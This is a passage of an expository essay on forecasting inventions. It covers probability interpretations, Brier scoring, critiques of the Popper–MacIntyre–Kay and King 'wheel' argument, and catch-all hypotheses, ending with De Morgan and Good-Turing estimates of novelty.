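# Predicting when major inventions will arrive, and why breakthroughs resist forecasting

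## What it means to forecast an invention

To forecast an invention is to predict, before it exists, what people will invent, whether they will succeed, or when. Companies do this when they plan research, and governments do it when they decide what to fund or regulate. The wheel is the standard puzzle case, because someone alive before the first wheel seemingly could not have estimated how likely its invention was without already having the idea for it.

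### What, whether and when

Suppose a forecaster claims that by 2040 drug companies will sell a pill that cures the common cold. She is predicting what the invention will be (a pill), whether it will come (yes) and when (by 2040), and she can be wrong about one of these without being wrong about the others. If a nasal spray cures colds in 2038, she was right that a cure would come by 2040 but wrong about its form. If the pill arrives in 2065, she was wrong only about the date. If she had named no date, nobody could ever show that she was wrong, because the cure might still come next year.

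How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what people know at the time. In 1900 nobody had described e-mail, so nobody could have wanted a program to filter out the unwanted messages. A forecaster that year could not have made even a wrong prediction about when the spam filter would arrive, because she had no concept of one.

The cold cure is easier to ask about. Nobody knows how to make one, but everybody can give a functional description of it, which states what an invention would do without saying how it would work. That is enough to ask whether and when a cure will arrive, because people would recognize the cure if it came. The description doesn't show which research would lead to a cure, or whether one is possible at all.

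Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a folding bicycle one kilogram lighter than this year's model. Her engineers have a design description, which explains how the bicycle works in enough detail to guide someone building it. They still have to choose the tubing, test the hinges and get the cost down. They more or less know what they will make, and the open question is mostly when it will be ready. They can estimate that by listing the remaining jobs and looking up how long such jobs took last time.

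A breakthrough here means an invention or discovery that needs an idea or method nobody has at the time of the forecast. A cure for the common cold qualifies, as did the spam filter in 1900. A lighter bicycle does not, unless it needs an alloy that no one can make yet. In that case, the engineers have a design for the bicycle but only a functional description of its frame. Functional descriptions vary in how much they specify. "Something that lets one person move a heavy load" fits a wheel, but also a sledge, a raft and a tame ox. Someone could well have had that thought before the first wheel, and it is debatable how much of the wheel they would have forecast by having it.

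### Two meanings of probability

Whether a forecaster can attach a probability to any of this depends partly on what "probability" means. On one view, the probability of an attribute within a group is the frequency of that attribute, or the share of the group's members that have it. The group is called the reference class, and in forecasting it is the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. How often the event has happened within that class is its base rate.

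Probability defined as frequency is hard to apply to events that happen only once. If a coin is tossed once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives this example in describing what philosophers call the problem of the single case. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted the consequence and held that "probability of death" means nothing when it refers to one person. By that standard, the probability of the first wheel being invented also means nothing, because that event happened only once.

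The usual solution is to put the single event into a class with others, but it is hard to decide which class to use. The encyclopedia's example is a man who asks for his probability of living to 80. He belongs to the groups of males, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and the share who reach 80 differs among them. For the cold cure, a forecaster might count all drugs that entered clinical trials, all diseases that have resisted fifty years of research, or all cures that newspapers have promised within fifteen years. Each class would give her a different base rate, and she could not tell from the tallies alone which to use.

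On the other view, a probability is a person's degree of belief in a claim, called a credence. A person can have a credence about an event that happens only once. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, made the idea more precise by tying it to betting. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if a cold cure is on sale by 2040 and nothing otherwise. Someone who would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 15p has a credence of 15% that a cure will be on sale by then.

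Betting prices also show why credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster values a ticket on "the first cure is a pill, by 2040" at 20p and a ticket on "the first cure is a spray, by 2040" at 10p, but values a ticket on "the first cure is a pill or a spray, by 2040" at only 25p. An opponent can sell her the two separate tickets for 30p and buy the combined ticket from her for 25p. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and she loses 5p. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. It is a theorem that a Dutch book can be made against anyone whose credences break the rules of probability, and only against such people.

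The rules only forbid her to contradict herself, though. They allow almost any starting opinion, including ones that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says we would normally call crazy. The betting definition also assumes that she has exactly one fair price for every ticket, but she may be willing to buy at 5p and sell only at 40p, or she may refuse to deal at all.

### Uncertainty without a number

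Two economists thought that refusal was often the right response. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" only for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He recognized two ways to measure a probability. One is to calculate it, as when we know without throwing a perfect die that each face has one chance in six. The other is to count past cases. Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar, but the share that burst is nearly constant, so the producer treats the loss as a cost like any other. Fire insurers do the same with buildings.

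Counting past cases gives a useful probability only if the cases are alike enough to group. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight notes that buildings are less alike than throws of a die. An insurer's figure therefore describes the group, and nobody would say with confidence that a particular building "really" has that chance of burning on a given day. An underwriter can use judgment to adjust the figure for a particular building, but Knight thought that many other hazards can't be usefully grouped at all. A first invention seems to be one of these, because there are no equally likely outcomes from which to calculate a probability, and the list of similar cases is short or disputed.

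John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, he wrote, and the weather is only moderately so. His examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, and "the obsolescence of a new invention". He held that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." The timing of obsolescence is hard to predict because an invention becomes obsolete when something better replaces it, so predicting the date means forecasting the next invention.

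Kay and King (2020), in *Radical Uncertainty*, redrew the distinction and argued that nobody could have given the invention of the wheel a probability. They call uncertainty resolvable if someone can look up the answer or describe the outcomes by a known probability distribution, and radical if neither is possible. In a separate article, Kay disputes the first step of the betting argument. He writes that rational people do not bet on most things, partly because whoever offers the bet probably knows more than they do. He is arguing against the view that prevailed in economics after the war. Milton Friedman put it most plainly when he wrote that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued in 1987 that economists had misread Knight and that he too assumed people act as if they had such probabilities, but Kay thinks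 this is rewriting history.

A forecaster with no reason to favour any outcome might give them all equal weight, but her answer then depends on how she describes the outcomes. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides under six inches. If every face area is equally likely instead, only a quarter do. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about when a cold cure will come can spread her belief evenly over the next fifty years or over the next fifty billion pounds of research spending. If spending grows over time, the second method gives later dates.

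Keynes himself said that people still have to act, and that they then behave as though they had added up the probabilities. Ramsey thought that every decision is in a sense a bet. A health ministry that declines to fund research on colds has in effect taken a position on the cure, whether or not anyone there would state a probability. Its choice makes sense for some credences and not for others, though this doesn't mean the ministry has a precise one. Anyone can produce a number for an invention if pressed, so it seems to matter more whether the numbers are any good. That is partly an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to score forecasts.

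### How to score a probability

The most common method for grading forecasts comes from meteorology. People at the US Weather Bureau had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier, who worked there, proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For yes-or-no questions, in the version most people use today, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score.

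Here are three forecasts about products going on sale by the end of a year:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter folding bicycle | 0.9 | on sale (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Longer-lasting bicycle lamp | 0.7 | not on sale (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Puncture-proof tyre | 0.2 | not on sale (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and someone who knew only that one product in three would succeed, and so answered one third every time, would have scored 0.22. The forecaster did a little better than either, and nearly all of her error comes from the lamp.

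Exaggerating would not have improved her expected score. If her real credence is p and she states q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. With a credence of 70%, she expects 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Brier wanted this property because earlier grading systems had given forecasters a reason to say something other than what they thought.

Brier also supplied a benchmark, the score a forecaster would get by giving the base rate every time. A forecast that cannot beat that score adds nothing to the base rate. In one run of ten forecasts it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.19. Brier's original scale runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 because he counted the gap for "rain" and the gap for "no rain" separately. Saying 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones as well as knowing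 how often it rains.

Calibration is a different test, which compares stated probabilities with how often such events happen. Of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should occur. The test connects the two meanings of probability by checking credences against frequencies. Brier ran it on 85 rain forecasts, sorted into bands by stated probability. Rain fell no more than half the time in any band, even the band from 80% upwards, so the forecaster was badly overconfident at the top of his scale. But good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful either. One who states the correct base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

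All of this works only if somebody lists the possible outcomes beforehand. Brier required that the outcomes not overlap and that they cover every possibility. "Rain or no rain" meets this requirement, and so does "a cold cure on sale by 2040, or not", which is why forecasters turn the question of when an invention will arrive into a yes-or-no question with a date. It is much harder to list what people will invent. Such a list covers everything only if it includes an entry for inventions nobody has thought of, and a separate formal literature addresses how much probability to give that entry.

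Even when a question is well posed, a single outcome can't prove a forecast wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose Anna gives the cold cure a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 and Ben gives it 30%. If the cure arrives, Anna's Brier score for that question is 0.81, which is poor, but her forecast may still have been right, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The outcome is only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. The cure's arrival is three times as probable under Ben's forecast as under Anna's. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours Anna by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, which should barely change anyone's mind.

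Forecasters are easier to compare on many forecasts than on one. If Anna and Ben had given 10% and 30% to each of twenty unrelated inventions and none had arrived, the odds in Anna's favour would be 0.9/0.7 raised to the twentieth power, roughly 150 to 1. For the first wheel, or the first of anything, the other nineteen cases have to come from the same forecaster's record on other questions or from other people's forecasts of other inventions. Someone then has to judge whether those cases are similar enough to count together, which is the reference class problem again.

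## The wheel argument from Popper to Kay and King

Anna and Ben could compare their forecasts because each had put a number on the cold cure. Kay and King deny that anyone could have put a number on the invention of the wheel. Kay reprinted the passage of *Radical Uncertainty* that contains their argument in a March 2020 blog post, *Coronavirus*. In a footnote, they trace the example to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who credited it to Karl Popper. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, also used it. These writers draw different conclusions from the example, so an objection that defeats Kay and King's argument may not apply to Popper's.

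### Popper on predicting knowledge

Popper was arguing against historicism. This was his name for the view that social scientists should aim to predict history, and can do so by discovering the laws or trends that drive it. Marxists who expected capitalism to collapse by economic necessity were among his targets. He first published *The Poverty of Historicism* as articles in 1944 and 1945, and later decided that they had shown only that historicism was an unproductive method. He summarized what he considered a real refutation in a preface dated July 1957, which also opens the Spanish translation, Popper's *La miseria del historicismo* (1972). It has five steps:

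1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development from which to predict history, as there are theories in physics from which to predict physical events.
5. Historicists therefore have the wrong aim, and historicism collapses.

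Popper called step 2 the decisive one, arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of 1957's knowledge rather than a future discovery.

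*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, replies that this is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean knowledge we don't have now, so of course we don't have it. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show that anyone will ever learn anything new.

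The critic would happily bet that people will keep gaining knowledge nobody anticipated, since they have done so often in the past. Popper could agree and keep most of his conclusion, but he would then be relying on an observation about the past, although he had claimed that his reasons were strictly logical. He would also be making a forecast himself, that knowledge will keep growing in ways that change history, and he needs that forecast to get from step 1 to a conclusion about the future.

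Popper admitted that his short argument was not a proof. He wrote that the proof consists in showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He had published a version in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, but by 1957 it no longer satisfied him. He published a fuller version in *The Open Universe* in 1982.

Suppose an astronomer's computer will finish a table of eclipse dates on Friday. To predict the whole table by Tuesday, the computer would have to complete the calculation by Tuesday, and the table would then be Tuesday's result. To predict everything it will do before Friday, it would also have to work out the steps of making that prediction. According to Popper, a predictor that tries this gets its answer only after the event. He applied the same reasoning to a society whose members predict one another, and concluded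 that no society can scientifically predict its own future state of knowledge.

This is a limit on predicting what the results will be. On Tuesday the astronomer may know that she will have the table by Friday, because she knows how long her computer takes. She can then predict whether and when she will have the table without predicting its contents. The limit also applies more to exact results than to rough ones. A student can't list the answers she will learn next term, but she may be able to predict from her past marks that she will get about 70 out of 100.

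Popper himself allowed more prediction than step 3 suggests. He said that economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions, and that he had ruled out predicting historical events only so far as new knowledge may influence them. The Mises Wire critic uses this limit to argue that a Marxist might still know that capitalism is doomed, even if nobody can foresee every important development. Popper could answer that some future discovery might save capitalism, and that the Marxist would have to show that none will. That seems a fair demand, but it has to be argued case by case, and the answer will differ between capitalism and, say, the number of people over eighty in 2050.

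### MacIntyre and Taleb on the wheel

The 1957 preface doesn't mention the wheel or probability. The wheel became well known through MacIntyre, who was also attacking the ambitions of social science. In his lecture *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), he argued that social events can't be explained scientifically because they lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), he attacked managers and officials who claim authority on the grounds that social science lets them predict what people will do.

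In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just done it. He concludes that nobody can predict the invention of the wheel, because predicting it requires saying what a wheel is, and saying that amounts to inventing it.

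Popper denied only that people can predict new knowledge by rational or scientific methods, so his argument didn't rule out a prophet with a lucky vision. MacIntyre's argument covers the prophet too, because a prophet also has to say what he foresees. But MacIntyre applies it only to what he calls radical conceptual innovation, meaning inventions that depend on a new concept, so it doesn't cover improvements such as a lighter folding bicycle.

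The prediction in the story comes true. The speaker said that somebody would invent the wheel within ten years, and somebody did so in under a minute. But he could not predict the wheel in detail without inventing it himself. The story therefore supports the claim that nobody can predict such an invention without making it, which is weaker than the claim that nobody can predict it at all.

The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that radical conceptual innovation is one of MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability. Another is that people cannot predict some of their own future actions. A woman still choosing between two jobs, for example, can't predict her choice without making it, much as the man in the story can't predict the wheel without inventing it. The other two are the game-like side of social life, in which people try to outguess each other, and small accidents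 that have large effects.

MacIntyre did not think that these made everything unpredictable. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the book, lists what he considered predictable: scheduled behaviour, statistical regularities, and the causal regularities of nature and society. The statistical regularities matter most for forecasting inventions. If the number of patent applications changes little from year to year, the patent office can plan for next year's applications without knowing what they will contain. MacIntyre also held that some events that nobody could have predicted can be explained afterwards. A historian may be able to say why people took up the wheel when they did, even if no one at the time could have predicted it.

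Morrison (1972), replying to the lecture in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, pointed out that if MacIntyre was right there could never be any social science, and she rejected his position. But MacIntyre had already accepted something close to that consequence, so it does not refute him on its own. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the lecture but thought MacIntyre could have made his case without appealing to unpredictability. In Taylor's view, many human events are unpredictable because how people interpret themselves is part of what those events are. A strike, for instance, depends on people seeing themselves as workers with a shared grievance. If that is the main source of unpredictability, the wheel is a poor example, because how a wheel works does not depend on how people see themselves.

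In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb retold the story with a Stone Age forecaster who has to write a report on the future for his tribe's chief planner. If he leaves out the wheel, he misses most of what will matter, but if he can foresee it, he already knows what a wheel looks like and can start building one. On this view, people can never forecast a technology far in advance, because anyone who knows enough to predict it also knows enough to start developing it.

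This works for the wheel because the step from beginning to finishing is short, but the step is much longer for fusion power. Physicists have known roughly how a fusion power station would work since the 1950s. It would heat hydrogen until the nuclei fused and use the heat to generate electricity. They started building experimental machines straight away, but nobody yet sells electricity from one. Throughout that time people could reasonably ask how likely fusion power was by a given year, and many got the answer wrong.

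### From unpredictable to improbable to neither

Kay and King go further than any of these writers. They say that before the wheel "no one could talk about the probability" of inventing it, and that afterwards "there was no uncertainty to discuss". To ask what the probability was, either before or after, "is not an intelligible question". They say much the same of the smartphone. A century ago, they write, a telephone that fits in a pocket, takes photographs, finds square roots, gives directions and holds a million novels was outside the scope of imagination rather than improbable. Kay had already used a similar example in a 2016 newspaper column, where he wrote that if someone had described a smartphone to Milton Friedman in 1976, Friedman would not have understood it, let alone been able to say how probable it was.

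Popper and MacIntyre made claims about what people can predict, but an unpredictable event can still have a probability. Nobody can predict when a particular atom of radium will decay, yet physicists give it a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years. So Kay and King need more than the Stone Age conversation to support their conclusion.

In the same passage, Kay and King extend the wheel argument to dangers that people have already described, such as the runaway climate change, pandemics and out-of-control robots that the astronomer Martin Rees has warned about. They grant that these are threats "we can at least perceive", but they say that anyone who puts probabilities on catastrophic pandemics or on subjection to robots misleads people, and that we can discuss such things only through stories. The wheel argument can't support this extension, because describing a pandemic doesn't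 start one. In a later article, Kay and King themselves distinguish the coronavirus pandemic from the wheel, which they say nobody could have imagined beforehand. They also distinguish it from a fair coin landing heads twenty times in a row, which has a known probability. Their objection to probabilities for pandemics has to rest on their separate claim that nobody knows the distribution from which such events come.

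### The argument in numbered steps

Kay and King wrote a few sentences about the wheel, not a formal proof. Here is one way to fill in the steps:

1. Nobody can give an event a probability without being able to say what the event is.
2. Nobody can say what the invention of the wheel is without saying what a wheel is.
3. Whoever first says what a wheel is has thereby invented it.
4. So nobody could have given the invention of the wheel a probability before it happened.
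5. After it happened, nobody was uncertain about it, so there was no probability left to give.
6. If nobody can give an event a probability before or after it happens, then asking for its probability is not an intelligible question.
7. So asking for the probability of inventing the wheel is not an intelligible question.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 is plausible if a probability is a credence, since nobody in 1900 could have held one about spam filters. It is false if a probability is a frequency. Radium atoms, for example, decayed at the same rate before Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898 as they have since, although nobody before then could have stated that rate. A first invention has no such frequency, so Kay and King can reasonably mean credences here. But this makes the conclusion in step 7 harder to reach, because it is about the question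 itself rather than what people once believed.

### Naming an invention by what it does

Premise 2 fails if a functional description is enough to identify an invention. Someone with no idea of a wheel could still have asked how likely it was that, within ten generations, one person would be able to move a load that then took four. A wheeled cart would have made this possible. The Mises Wire critic mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build one, but he attributes this objection to Popper's other critics and prefers his own.

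Kay and King's examples also count against them here. They quote the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. Kelvin thought that a machine nobody had yet made to work was extremely unlikely to succeed, and within a few years he turned out to be wrong. He could hardly have been wrong about the question without understanding it.

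The smartphone is similar. A reader in 1920 knew what telephones, photographs, square roots and novels were, so she could have understood most of Kay and King's description of the device, though she would have found it astonishing and might have had no idea how likely it was. Friedman would have found it easier to understand, because by 1976 shops were selling pocket calculators. Kay may well be right that any probability Friedman gave would have been worthless, but that is different from saying Friedman would not have understood the question.

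The best reply is that a question about moving loads covers more than the wheel, since a sledge or an ox might also make the answer yes. If a forecaster gives 60% to "some new way of moving heavy loads", she can't say how much of that 60% belongs to the wheel, because she doesn't know that the wheel is one of the ways.

This is a limit, but how much it matters depends on what the description leaves out. "A cure for the common cold" leaves out the chemistry, which most patients don't care about, while "a new way of moving heavy loads" leaves out almost everything that later made the wheel important, including pulleys, watermills and clocks. A forecaster who gave the wheel a high probability under that description, and was right, would still have foreseen very little of what followed.

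Kay raises a related worry in his column about Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing forecasters. Kay writes that Tetlock has to make his questions "narrow and uninteresting" to get them precise enough to score. "How will the Syrian war develop" becomes "How many Syrian refugees will land in Europe in 2016?" Forecasts of inventions face the same trade-off, though not always so severely. Whether a cold cure will be on sale by 2040 is an interesting question that is precise enough to score. But people may also want to know what medicine as a whole will be like in 2040, and no set of dated yes-or-no questions would fully answer that.

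### Not thought of, or not thinkable

Kay and King also conflate two ways an outcome can be missing from a forecast. Following Taleb, they compare the wheel to the black swans that Europeans found in Australia. They write in Prospect that the convicts on the first ships to Australia would not have speculated about swans of other colours, because the thought would not have occurred to them. That is probably true of most of the convicts, but anyone who knew the words "black" and "swan" could have had the thought. The Roman poet Juvenal used a black swan as an image of a rare thing in the early second century.

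The black swan was therefore an unconceived possibility for the convicts, meaning an outcome that nobody making the forecast had thought of. They could have offered odds on it if somebody had asked. The spam filter was harder to conceive of in 1900, because somebody would first have had to explain electronic computers, then messages between them, and then why anyone would send millions of unwanted ones. MacIntyre's word "radical" fits the spam filter better than the swan. It isn't obvious which kind of case the wheel was. That depends on what people already had and what they had already thought of doing with it, which philosophers can't settle by reasoning alone.

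A forecaster can also go to the other extreme and describe nothing about the invention. The head of a patent office can be nearly certain that the applications of the next ten years will include some inventions nobody has yet thought of. Kay and King also forecast unconceived possibilities when they write that when our world ends, the cause will "likely" be something we have failed even to imagine.

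They judge unimagined outcomes more probable than the dangers that Rees and his colleagues have listed. They could reply that they object only to numbers, and "likely" is not a number, but their comparison still ranks unimagined events by probability. Defending a particular figure is harder, and formal models of unconceived possibilities try to solve that problem. Such forecasts also have limited use, because they can help the head of the patent office decide how many examiners to hire but not what those examiners should study.

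### Describing and building

Premise 3 equates describing a wheel with inventing one. This is wrong for most inventions. Inventors have described perpetual motion machines in great detail, but nobody has invented one, because they cannot work. Fusion power stations probably can work, but nobody has built a commercial one after about seventy years of descriptions.

Even the wheel needed more than the idea of a disc turning on a rod. Somebody had to find wood that would not split, cut a disc that was round enough, and fit it to the rod loosely enough to turn but tightly enough not to wobble. Someone who had only the idea could have asked how long this work would take and been unsure of the answer.

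MacIntyre could reply that he meant inventing the concept, after which only the construction remains. In that sense, whoever first describes the wheel has invented it. But forecasters usually want to know when people will be able to use something, and they can ask that instead. The two speakers in the Stone Age conversation, for example, can still bet afterwards on whether anyone will have a working cart before winter.

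MacIntyre's argument is strongest in mathematics. A mathematician who writes out every step of a proof has proved the theorem, with nothing left to build, so nobody can predict a complete proof without finding it. Yet mathematicians often state a theorem long before anyone can prove it, and the statement serves as a functional description of the missing proof. Without knowing any step of that proof, they can estimate how likely it is that someone will prove the theorem within ten years.

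### Predicting someone else's discovery

According to step 4, nobody could have given a probability for the wheel's invention, but the premises only cover people who lack the concept. A teacher who knows how to prove Pythagoras's theorem can estimate a 70% chance that a bright pupil will find a proof by the end of the lesson. Similarly, a traveller from a country with wheels could estimate how soon people in a country without them would make one. Neither has to make the discovery in order to predict it, because both already know about it.

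Popper's extension of the argument to whole societies provides an answer. When humanity invented its first wheel, there was no teacher or traveller who already knew about wheels. The same is true of anything nobody knows today, so when we forecast breakthroughs we are in the pupil's position.

But people can also predict discoveries when they don't know the answer. A woman whose car won't start can predict from her mechanic's record with other cars that he will know what is wrong with hers by Friday, even though neither of them knows now. Popper's sentence about not anticipating what we shall know only tomorrow does not apply to her, because she can predict that the mechanic will find the fault without predicting what it is.

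A defender of the wheel argument would point out that the mechanic chooses from a list of familiar faults, whereas nobody had thought of the wheel before it was invented. This difference makes the woman's forecast much safer than a forecast of a breakthrough, but it doesn't make forecasting a breakthrough impossible. The record of people who tackle hard problems with no known solution is evidence about the next such problem if they succeed at a fairly steady rate, but not if their successes follow no pattern. Which of these is true depends on whether the past cases are similar enough to form a reference class, and that can't be determined by logic.

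### Looking back at the wheel

People often ask how probable an event was after they know that it happened, which counts against premise 5, the claim that the invention left no probability to ask about. A fair die that lands on six still had a one in six chance of doing so. If a cold cure goes on sale in 2038, it will still make sense to ask whether Anna's 10% was reasonable given what she knew. A historian might likewise ask how likely a certain people in 4000 BC were, given their tools and needs, to build a wheel within a thousand years.

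Kay and King would say that the die is different, because everyone knows how dice behave. They are right that the historian has a much harder job. She would have to choose which other peoples to compare. Two careful historians might reach very different answers, but they would both have to understand the question in order to disagree about its answer.

Premise 6 is wrong for a similar reason, because a question can have a meaning even if nobody can answer it. Nobody will ever know how many wolves were alive in Europe at midnight on 1 January 1000, but the claim that there were 60,000 is still easy to understand.

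Kay and King have a better defence here than elsewhere. Unlike the number of wolves, which was a fact whether or not anyone counted them, a credence exists only if somebody holds it. If nobody before the wheel could have had a credence about it, there seems to be nothing for the question to be about. But even then, the question "What credence did people have in the wheel before anyone had thought of it?" makes sense, and the answer is that they had none. Historians can also still ask how strongly the evidence pointed towards a wheel, although people who think that evidence never fixes a single reasonable credence will expect a wide range for an answer.

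### The claim that survives

The valid part of the argument is narrower than any of the conclusions its users drew. Nobody can forecast an invention's design in full detail before anyone has that design, because a forecaster who could describe it completely would already have it. This is true by definition, and it holds for proofs, drugs and spam filters as well as for wheels.

The claim is about what people will invent, and it allows for degrees. A Stone Age forecaster who predicted "something round" would have done a little of the inventor's work, and one who predicted "something round that turns on a rod" would have done much more. The claim does not rule out forecasting whether or when an invention that does a certain job will arrive.

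The wheel argument does rule out one way of estimating when a breakthrough will arrive. The bicycle manufacturer could estimate when her new model would be ready from a list of the remaining jobs. Nobody can complete such a list for a breakthrough, because one of the entries would have to contain the missing idea. Someone forecasting the cold cure can write "find out how to stop the virus" on her list, but she can't break that entry into tasks of known length. She has to base any date on something other than a plan, such as how long comparable problems took to solve.

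## Probabilities for possibilities nobody has described

The forecaster of the cold cure can't list all the tasks that would lead to one, and she may not be able to list all the kinds of cure either. This is a problem because a standard probability model, like Brier's score, requires the probabilities of the listed outcomes to add up to 100%. In a discussion published in 1962, which *The “catch-all” factor* (2015) reprints, the statistician George Barnard objected that they add up to 100% only if the list covers every possibility. He thought nobody could ever list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data.

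A list of possibilities can be too coarse as well as too short. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson imagine an Australian conservationist who wants to release a moth to get rid of an invasive cactus. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the moth will eat the cactus and a 10% chance that it won't. One of these has to happen, so her list covers everything. But she hasn't considered that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest itself.

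The two possibilities that a cold cure will or won't be on sale by 2040 are complete in the same way. If somebody thinks of a new kind of cure next year, it will be one more way for the answer to be yes. An incomplete list of cures therefore matters most to a forecaster who wants to predict what the cure will be, although overlooking a promising kind may also lead her to underestimate the chance that there will be a cure.

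### An entry for everything else

The obvious fix is to add an entry for "something not on my list", which philosophers call the catch-all. The forecaster might give a 50% chance that the first cold cure will be a pill, 30% that it will be a nasal spray and 20% that it will be something else. The philosopher Abner Shimony recommended a catch-all in 1970 to help scientists keep an open mind, but he advised against giving it a number, according to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016).

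It is easy to give the catch-all, "something else", a starting probability but hard to update it, because nobody knows how probable the evidence would be if it were true. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating, requires that number for every hypothesis. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

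Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is 1 in 10 billion with precautions and about 1 in 3,000 without them, so she seems to have overwhelming evidence against the kitchen. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case all five tests were bound to be positive.

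Suppose she had first given "something else" a probability of 0.1% and split the rest equally between a careful kitchen and a careless one. If "something else" makes five positive tests certain, its probability rises to about 86%. If it makes them only 1 in 10,000 likely, its probability falls to about 0.06%. Before she thought of the strips, she had no way to choose between these answers.

The inspector had reason to keep even an entry with a probability of only 0.1%. As her case illustrates, an unlikely explanation can end up as the best one if it predicts the evidence much better than its rivals do. In *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, Fitelson and Thomason (2008) argue against leaving out such entries.

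Wenmackers and Romeijn respond by using a set of probability functions for the catch-all instead of a single one. This represents uncertainty more accurately, but it may not help the inspector much. If she lets the probability of the evidence given "something else" range from 0% to 100%, the updated probability of "something else" could be anything from 0% to 86%.

When somebody thinks of a new possibility, the forecaster can take its probability out of the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a separate possible cause of a patient's symptoms. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and worried that it would leave less and less for later theories. If the catch-all starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 10%, the second 5% and the third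 2.5%, even if the third is as good as the first.

More basically, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person could grasp a catch-all for every other way the world might be, because she would need some idea of the whole to subtract what she had already listed. They accept a narrower catch-all, covering only the possibilities she suspects she has left out. "Some other kind of cold cure" seems acceptable on this view, because she knows what a cure would do.

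### Estimating novelty from past novelty

One way to decide how much probability the catch-all should get is to look at how often new kinds of thing have turned up before. A naturalist in unfamiliar country may expect to see crows but never have thought of a giant panda. Zabell (1992) points out in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that if she keeps finding new species, she can conclude that the region is rich in them and that she is unlikely to see any particular one again soon.

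The mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838. Suppose someone knows of t kinds before she starts and then makes N observations. The rule gives a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) that the next observation will be of a new kind. If she has observed a known kind n times, the probability that it comes up next is (n + 1)/(N + t + 1).

Zabell explains the rule with an urn that holds one black ball and t balls of different colours. Someone draws a ball at random. If it is coloured, she puts it back with another of the same colour. If it is black, she puts it back with a ball of a new colour. Each draw adds a coloured ball, so the chance of drawing the black ball and introducing a new colour keeps falling.

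Suppose a patent examiner starts with no list of kinds and sorts the next 100 inventions into 30 kinds, 12 of which appear only once. De Morgan's rule gives a chance of 1/101, or about 1%, that the next invention will be of a new kind. This seems too low when 30 of the 100 inventions introduced a new kind, and the rule would give the same 1% if all 100 had been bicycles.

A later method, published by I. J. Good in 1953, uses more of the data. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in breaking German codes during the war. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. For the examiner this is 12/100, or 12%.

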